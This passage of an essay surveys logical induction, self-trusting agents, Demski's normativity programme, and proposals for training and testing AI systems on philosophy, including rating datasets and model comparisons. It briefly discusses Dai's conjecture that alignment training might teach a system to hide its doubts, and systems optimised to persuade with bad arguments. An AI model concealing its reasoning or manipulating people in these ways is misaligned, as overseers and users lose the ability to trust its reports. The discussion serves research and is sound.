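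Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, replaced this requirement with a weaker one based on a market. Each logical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps proving theorems. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. (A strategy is efficient here if the computing time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.)

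Suppose a program prints only even numbers, but nobody has proved that it always will, and each output takes years to compute. If the reasoner keeps charging 60 cents for a share that pays a dollar if the next output is even, a trader can keep buying and make 40 cents on each share. The price therefore has to rise towards a dollar long before anyone has computed the later outputs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the same argument applies to any pattern that an efficient method can detect.

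Garrabrant and colleagues constructed a logical inductor that a computer can run. They proved that the probability it assigns to each sentence converges, and that these limits obey the laws of probability. If the digits of π look random to every efficient method, the probability it assigns to "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10% as n grows.

They also proved a kind of self-trust. If a logical inductor supposes that it will later price a claim above 80 cents, its current price for the claim under that supposition is roughly 80 cents or more. This does not lead to Löb's difficulty, because the inductor settles on intermediate prices for self-referential sentences. Consider the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price were clearly below 50 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would profit by buying it, and if the price were clearly above, they would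 profit by selling. The price of such sentences therefore approaches 50 cents over time. The inductor handles Putnam's sequence, which always adds the digit that a rule considers less likely, in a similar way. It can't predict the digits, but it learns to stop being confident about them.

The self-trust theorem gives no useful bound on when a reasoner's trust in itself becomes justified. We could arbitrarily change a logical inductor's prices for the first trillion days and it would still be a logical inductor, just as a rule for estimating frequencies can be wildly wrong for a trillion coin tosses and still converge. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The theorem also applies only to a reasoner that keeps running the same algorithm. It doesn't establish whether the reasoner should trust a version of itself that runs a different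 one, or whether avoiding losses to traders is the right standard.

### When would an agent leave itself alone?

Demski and colleagues study agents that choose actions by expected utility. They say an agent "trusts" its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance. A property "tiles", in their usage, if it persists through time because the agent has no motive to change it.

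Many ordinary ways of making decisions do not tile. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100, but only if it predicted that you would pay on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses you $10, so an agent that considers only the outcomes still possible will refuse. Before the toss, the same agent would therefore want to modify itself so that it would pay. Wei Dai's updateless agent pays, because it does what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

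Demski and colleagues first consider an updateless agent that chooses a policy in advance for every situation it might face. If an agent's reward depends only on its behaviour, and not on how it produces that behaviour, then for any plan that includes self-modification there is another that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never has a reason to prefer the modification. But no realistic agent could plan everything in advance, and because this one does, it never has to trust a decision it can't yet predict.

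An agent that makes one choice at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it will press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it is 90 percent sure that its other choice will be red, pressing red has an expected value of $4.50 and pressing green only $1, so it may end up pressing red twice. Demski and colleagues therefore assume that such problems do not arise, and that each modification changes what the agent does in only one situation. Under these and other assumptions, they prove that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, even though it doesn't know what it will later choose.

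Their most doubtful assumption is that the agent doesn't underestimate how good its later choice will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an informal research note, loosens the requirement. If the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most ε, modifying itself can look at most ε better than leaving itself unchanged. This apparent advantage therefore disappears only if learning reduces the error towards zero for every modification the agent might consider.

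Demski and colleagues hoped to use logical induction to make the agent more realistic, but an updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. They suggest ways to fix this but offer no theorem. Even a complete theorem would show only that an agent is content with itself, and an agent with a terrible utility function could be just as content.

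### Learning norms at every level

Abram Demski's earlier programme gives the system more room to change its standards. In *Normativity* (2020), he argued that a system learning human values would find a process of revising our views rather than a fixed truth. This process "can change its mind about any particular thing", including what makes a revision legitimate.

A company training a system to judge philosophical essays could reward it for matching readers' scores, but readers may overrate long essays, so the scores are not a perfect loss function. The company could have experts correct the scores, but the experts have biases too, so there is no perfect feedback either. Demski wants the system to be able to reinterpret what people tell it, for instance by learning that some past praise was really for length. It should also learn at every level, from how to judge essays to how to learn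 from judgments, and so on. People can't give separate feedback at infinitely many levels, so lessons such as "prefer simpler explanations" have to carry over from one level to another.

Demski also wants people to be able to give feedback on the reasoning itself. If the system marks an essay down because its author is unknown, a reader should be able to object to that step even if the final mark is right. He wants the feedback to cover the whole process, including any overseer added to examine the system's reasoning, because the overseer may reason badly too. A second overseer checking the first would have the same problem.

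He illustrates this with two kinds of infinity. Ordinal numbers describe positions in a sequence. The first infinite ordinal is ω, and ω + 1 comes after it. An overseer placed above all the finite levels would be like ω, since it would need another above it. Cardinal numbers describe sizes, and adding one to the smallest infinite cardinal, ℵ₀, leaves it unchanged. Demski is looking for a level like ℵ₀, one that oversees itself and so needs nothing above it.

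### Hypotheses that judge one another

Demski thinks that ordinary Bayesian updating can't do this. Suppose three hypotheses about the essays, A, B and C, start with equal probability. A gives the next observation a probability of 0.8, while B and C each give it 0.4. By Bayes' rule, A rises to 0.5 and B and C both fall to 0.25, even though A implies that C relies on a bad way of reasoning.

Bayes' rule keeps B and C equally probable because they predicted the observation equally well, even though we might expect C to fall below B now that we trust A more. To lower C, we need a further rule for how trust in one hypothesis affects trust in another. If C also counts against A, or A implies something about its own reliability, how much we trust each hypothesis depends on how much we already trust it. Demski says it is unclear how such updates should work.

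A Bayesian could reply that "C relies on bad reasoning" is just another proposition, and she can assign it a probability. Demski grants that she can update on any proposition, but objects that the well-known guarantees for Bayesian learners, such as Solomonoff's, concern predicting observations. They do not ensure that someone who hears that a few hypotheses rely on bad reasoning will learn to recognise the fault in other hypotheses.

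### What constrains a system that can revise anything?

A commenter called Bunthut objected that Demski's aims conflict, because a formal theory of such a system has to assume something that the system then can't revise. If the system could revise anything, Bunthut wrote, "it could only be limited by the physically possible", and calling it rational would rule nothing out.

Demski answered with a comparison to a programmable computer. The hardware is fixed but puts very few limits on which programs can run on it. Solomonoff's method is more restrictive because, although it can learn almost any pattern, it can never learn to stop using Bayes' rule to compare hypotheses. Demski wants something in between, a fixed underlying learning system that could still learn any particular way of choosing hypotheses.

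This is a good answer to the charge of incoherence. Bunthut partly accepted it, but added that an AI system might one day have reason to replace its hardware. The answer still implies that something stays fixed, as Koch argued it must whenever a system makes a definite decision. It also doesn't explain what guides the revisions. A computer that can run any program can run bad ones, so telling good revisions from bad ones depends mostly on the initial beliefs and the feedback.

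Another commenter compared the system to Neurath's ship, in which people hold some parts steady while they change others. Demski accepted the comparison but said that simply running the process faster might make the ship worse. He wants to spell out how each part of the system adjusts the others, so that people can see which ways of speeding it up are good.

Nobody in this exchange had a working design. Demski had tried one but concluded that it did not let the system reinterpret feedback as he wanted. Jérémy, who reviewed the programme with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, pointed out that a process that examines itself depends heavily on its starting beliefs, and that two such processes won't necessarily reach the same conclusions about norms. Maria and Tom, for instance, each removed every conflict from their own views about killing one person to save five, and ended up further apart than before.

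## Could AI systems bootstrap a better philosophical method?

A system that can revise any of its norms needs something to guide the revisions, and in philosophy nobody can say exactly what that should be. For this reason Wei Dai, who proposed the updateless agent, considers philosophy one of the hardest kinds of work to hand over to AI safely.

### Wei Dai's doubts

Dai thinks we understand scientific progress much better than philosophical progress. Mathematicians can write down the axioms and rules they use in proofs, and Solomonoff's theory gives an idealised account of learning from observations. Both accounts are incomplete, but philosophers have no comparable account of how they slowly make progress on a question over years of thought. Dai would therefore find it suspicious if the AI methods that speed up science happened to work equally well for philosophy.

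People can make progress without such a theory. Scientists managed for centuries before Solomonoff, and Church refuted Ayer's formula without a theory of philosophy. The lack of one matters more to somebody training an AI system, who has to decide which outputs to reward. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai compares the problem to that of image generators at the time, which produced beautiful landscapes but gave people four or six fingers. Developers have since been able to make hands much better because anyone can spot a bad hand and a photographer can always take more pictures of good ones. But good philosophy is scarce, a lot of unhelpful writing carries the same label, and experts can't quickly produce more good philosophy or agree on when a system has improved.

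Dai also fears that training meant to make AI systems safe could make them worse philosophers. Developers try to align a system, or get it to act on human values or intentions, but philosophers still disagree about what values are. A system might give a 20 percent chance to moral realism, the view that some acts are right or wrong whatever anybody thinks. If realism is true, the right act may sometimes differ from what people want, so the system can't be certain that it should always do what they want. Training that rewards certainty on this point would penalise the reasoning that leads to doubt. The system might come to deny realism, profess uncertainty about ethics in general without ever applying it to its own values, or learn to hide its doubts.

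This is a conjecture, and Dai says he is unsure how much weight to give it. It is strongest as an objection to training that rewards a system for what it claims to believe. Developers could try to reward conduct and leave the system's doubts alone, since a doctor can doubt every theory of ethics and still keep her patients' secrets. They could also use one system for philosophical research and another for taking actions. Researchers could look for the effect Dai describes by giving a model moral arguments before and after alignment training, some about people's duties and some about an AI system's. Philosophers would grade the replies without knowing which version wrote them. If Dai is right, the replies about AI systems should be worse after training.

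### Does philosophical skill come with general ability?

Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous writer, is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay published by the research organisation Forethought. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, not for understanding time or knowledge, yet people have worked out some philosophical truths, such as that logical positivism is false. If general reasoning ability was enough for that, a very capable AI system might acquire philosophical skill without specific training in it. Bentham's Bulldog estimates a roughly 60 percent chance that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. The writer also concedes that better reasoning might only make a system's views more coherent, leaving it wrong if it started from wrong views.

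Timothy Williamson holds that philosophy is a science, though not a natural one, and that it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. If he is right, there is no special reason for AI progress to stop at philosophy. But even if the methods are alike, a mistake in philosophy is much less likely to show up in practice than one in physics.

Clay and Ontiveros expect AI to speed up philosophical progress significantly and compare its possible effect to that of writing. This could happen even if AI systems were poor judges. A philosopher who can recognize good objections would still benefit from a chatbot that gave her fifty, even if only two were good.

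Others doubt that anyone can do good philosophy just by thinking. In a reply to *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, where Dai asks why so few people work on the subject, a commenter wrote that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. The commenter expected to learn more philosophy by building a company. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify, and the commenter's main example was why people do things, which is largely a question for psychologists. The exchange gives a good reason to want an external check on philosophy but does not identify one. If the commenter is right, AI systems that argue only with one another are especially likely to reach wrong conclusions.

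Another commenter told Dai that people would notice if AI systems were bad at philosophy and would refuse to rely on them, just as nobody would use an AI mathematician that couldn't do mathematics. Dai replied that systems optimised for persuasion could win people over with bad arguments. He added that a country can usually recover from a bad economic policy, but some philosophical mistakes could be permanent, for example if a religious group used future technology to lock in its present values.

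### Grading arguments without an answer key

Whether people would notice a better philosophical method depends on whether they can measure philosophical ability. Nobody has an answer key for philosophy, so *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) grades arguments instead of conclusions. It contains 951 critiques of short texts on ethics, decision theory, AI safety and other subjects. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of them, and five co-authors and colleagues rated some. The raters scored each critique on whether its claims were correct, how clear it was, how central a point it attacked and how well the attack succeeded, and gave it an overall mark.

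One of the texts is an attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The objection in one critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because that premise is only about what she believes. The moral claim comes in with the second premise, since her beliefs about what people ought to do can't all be true unless people ought to do those things. Three human raters gave the critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised its insight.

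The table compares the best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5, with three of the human raters. Each figure is a weighted average of the differences from Cooper's first ratings, so lower is better.

| Human rater | Critiques compared | Human's difference from Cooper | GPT-5's difference from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

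GPT-5 was worse than all three, though not by a wide margin. The comparison may be slightly unfair to it, because the researchers deliberately added critiques on which the best AI judges disagreed. But a model could score well without understanding much, since long critiques by the researchers were almost always strong and long critiques by models were usually weak.

The human ratings seem to measure more than the raters' opinions. In a trial with 52 critiques, only three large disagreements remained after the raters had discussed their scores for seven or eight hours. They agreed closely on the strength of one critique even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was true. But the raters work together, and philosophers from another tradition might have graded differently.

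The results give mixed evidence on whether philosophical skill comes with general ability. Newer and larger models usually judged critiques better, but letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. Extra reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's error in ranking critiques of the same text from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how good the best current models are.

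*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that tests whether models understand theories about the nature of law and can apply them to legal reasoning. A model could do both perfectly and still be unable to judge which theory is right. Bentham's Bulldog ranks current models above most undergraduates and below doctoral students in philosophy generally, but this is one person's impression.

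### A ladder of graders

The Forethought essay proposes improving AI philosophers in stages. Human philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, and developers use the grades to train better ones. The best of these grade the next generation, and so on. Graders should reward skill, not agreement with their own views, and the ratings of those 52 critiques suggest that people can do this at least some of the time. The plan also assumes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can write. A reader may see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit's work is excellent without being able to match it.

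That is plausible for refutations. Church's argument against Ayer took ingenuity to find, but any logician could check it. Recognising a good theory is harder, because it has to survive every objection, including those nobody has thought of yet, and a reader who finds no fault may have missed one. Weak graders may also fail to recognise good work at all. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest models Cooper and colleagues tested, scored 0.158 at ranking critiques, barely better than random.

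Even fairly reliable graders could go wrong over many generations. The table assumes that each promotion independently has a 0.9 probability of being sound, meaning that the new grader is a better judge than the old one. The last column also assumes that people catch and reverse four out of five bad promotions. Nobody has measured these rates.

| Promotions | Chance that all are sound | Chance if people catch 4 in 5 bad ones |
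|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 82% |
| 20 | 12% | 67% |

Catching mistakes helps a great deal, but it gets harder as the systems improve. A system promoted by mistake then judges its successors and may favour those that share its fault. Human philosophers could check the early promotions, but they might not be able to follow the later systems' work. If they catch four in five bad promotions throughout, the chance that all ten promotions are sound is 82 percent, but it falls to 53 percent if they catch none after the fifth promotion.

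Some faults would be missed by every grader, however lucky the individual promotions were. If the philosophers at the bottom of the ladder overrate elegant prose, developers will train each generation to write more elegantly, and each will pass the preference on. The choice of philosophers would also affect which systems are promoted. A follower of Jacques Derrida and a logician, for example, might each regard the other's best work as barely philosophy. The essay allows that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally skilled, in which case grading for skill could not decide between them.

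### Shulman's contest

The essay describes a proposal by Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of AI, as perhaps the most promising. Developers would train several highly capable systems to follow different norms of reasoning. One might put more weight on intuitions, another on simplicity. The systems would compete on questions whose answers people can check, in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting. People would then ask the winners philosophical questions and trust their answers.

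This plan has an external check that the ladder lacks. A system that reasoned like Stich's gamblers would make bad forecasts and lose, even if its norms seemed sensible to itor its graders. But the contest can't distinguish between norms that give the same answers to every checkable question. Imagine two systems, Plain and Mixed. Plain always chooses the simplest theory that fits what people have observed. Mixed does the same wherever a check is possible, but elsewhere it chooses the theory that best fits intuitions about particular cases.

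| Question | Plain | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Will it rain tomorrow? | 70 percent | 70 percent |
| Is this proof valid? | No | No |
| May a surgeon kill one patient to save five? | Yes, since "save the greater number" is simplest | No, since almost everyone finds it abhorrent |

The two systems tie on every forecast and proof, no matter how many questions the organisers set, so the contest gives no reason to believe either system about the surgeon.

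Many people reason like Mixed, which weakens the objection that it is contrived because its norms change exactly where the checking stops. They distrust intuition in physics, where it has often been wrong, and rely on it in ethics, where they have little else to go on. It is hard to tell whether Mixed makes an unjustified exception for ethics or Plain extends a rule for physics to a subject it doesn't suit, because settling that would require already knowing a good deal about philosophical method. The finding that extra reasoning hardly helped models judge critiques also suggests that a skill trained on checkable questions may not carry over to philosophy.

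The organisers could add philosophical questions whose answers people are already confident about. But an answer key written before 1963 might well have included the definition of knowledge that Gettier refuted. A safer test might use mistakes that philosophers later recognised. For instance, developers could train a system only on texts from before 1949 and see whether it finds the flaw in Ayer's formula. This would show whether the system's norms help it find errors, though mostly errors that logic can expose.

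Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the contest may fail, and says that if it does, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that AI systems had found the right answers. Even if that is true, it isn't a reason to trust the winners. Shulman himself said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that society may need to do a lot of work on its ability to "trust, verify, and test" honest advice from AI.

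### A written constitution for reasoning

The competing systems in Shulman's plan would each follow an "epistemic constitution", a set of norms for forming beliefs. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) argues that developers should write down such norms for the systems people already use, as Anthropic did with its ethical principles.

His main evidence concerns how models treat the source of an argument. In a preregistered study, he gave models short policy arguments and changed only the name of the group said to be making them. The table shows the average strength ratings, from 0 to 1, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave two arguments about American AI policy. CODEPINK is an anti-war organisation.

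| Argument | Attributed to CODEPINK | Attributed to College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

The model marked the national-security argument much lower when it came from an unexpected source, whereas a simple preference for Republicans would have raised the scores of both arguments under their name. Loi thinks that doubt about whether CODEPINK would say this may have affected the score for the argument itself. The study supports this explanation but can't rule out others, because the two groups also differ in familiarity, credibility and expertise. He also found effects that depended on the argument in Anthropic models, but only small ones in GPT-4o.

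In an earlier, exploratory set of 26 tests, he found that Claude Sonnet 4 gave conflicting accounts of its own norms. It ended one conversation by saying that an argument's strength should not depend on who makes it, and another by stressing the importance of considering the source. Its answers never specified when each norm applies, though both can be right in some cases. Who wrote a proof doesn't matter to someone who can check it, but a tobacco executive who admits that smoking is dangerous may deserve extra belief because the admission is against his interests.

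Loi proposes eight principles. A system should state its reasons, show where its claims come from, answer challenges with reasons, express suitable confidence and represent disagreements fairly. It should also give the same verdict when only the framing changes, and give extra weight to testimony that the speaker made a real sacrifice to give. Under the remaining principle, revisability, it should revise its norms of reasoning when it meets a good reason to, but not merely because people keep pressing it. For instance, a record of frauds that a bank's own audits missed would be a reason for a model to trust those audits less, but a user insisting ten times that it should trust them would not be a reason to change its policy.

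Loi tests a norm by asking whether people who want inquiry to stay cooperative and self-correcting could reasonably reject it. This brings back the dilemma about replacing standards, because the system has to use its present norms to decide which objections are reasonable. Loi leaves open whether developers should put the principles into training or into instructions, and he does not say who would make the final decision on an amendment. Written norms have an advantage over unstated habits because an outsider can read two written norms and notice that they conflict. Loi has not tested whether his principles would make a system more accurate. Shulman's contest could test this for checkable subjects, with Loi's principles as one of the competitors.

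### Would agreement show that the answers are right?

Bentham's Bulldog recommends using several of these methods and trusting AI systems where very different approaches converge. Such agreement is stronger evidence when the systems reach it independently. Suppose a philosophical claim seems as likely to be true as false, and five systems each endorse true claims 70 percent of the time and false ones 30 percent. If the systems are independent and all five endorse the claim, the probability that it is true rises to nearly 99 percent. If they instead answer independently only half the time, and otherwise all repeat an answer from their shared training that is as reliable as one system's, their agreement raises the probability to just 74 percent. A single system's endorsement would raise it to 70 percent.

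These figures are invented, but models from different companies do make many of the same mistakes on questions with known answers. Alignment training could add another source of agreement in philosophy. If Dai is right and every company trains its systems out of the same doubts, the systems will all give the same answer about whether an AI should serve human wishes, whether or not that answer is true, so their agreement would be especially weak evidence for it.

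Researchers could test where an agreement comes from by training several systems without the writings of a view's best-known defenders and checking whether the systems still arrive at the view. Agreement would also be more impressive if the systems rejected what most of their training texts say, particularly if they gave an argument that people could check. Disagreement between systems with nearly the same training can be useful too. If Plain and Mixed were trained on the same books and disagree about the surgeon, those books can't explain the difference, so researchers can look for the norm on which the systems differ.
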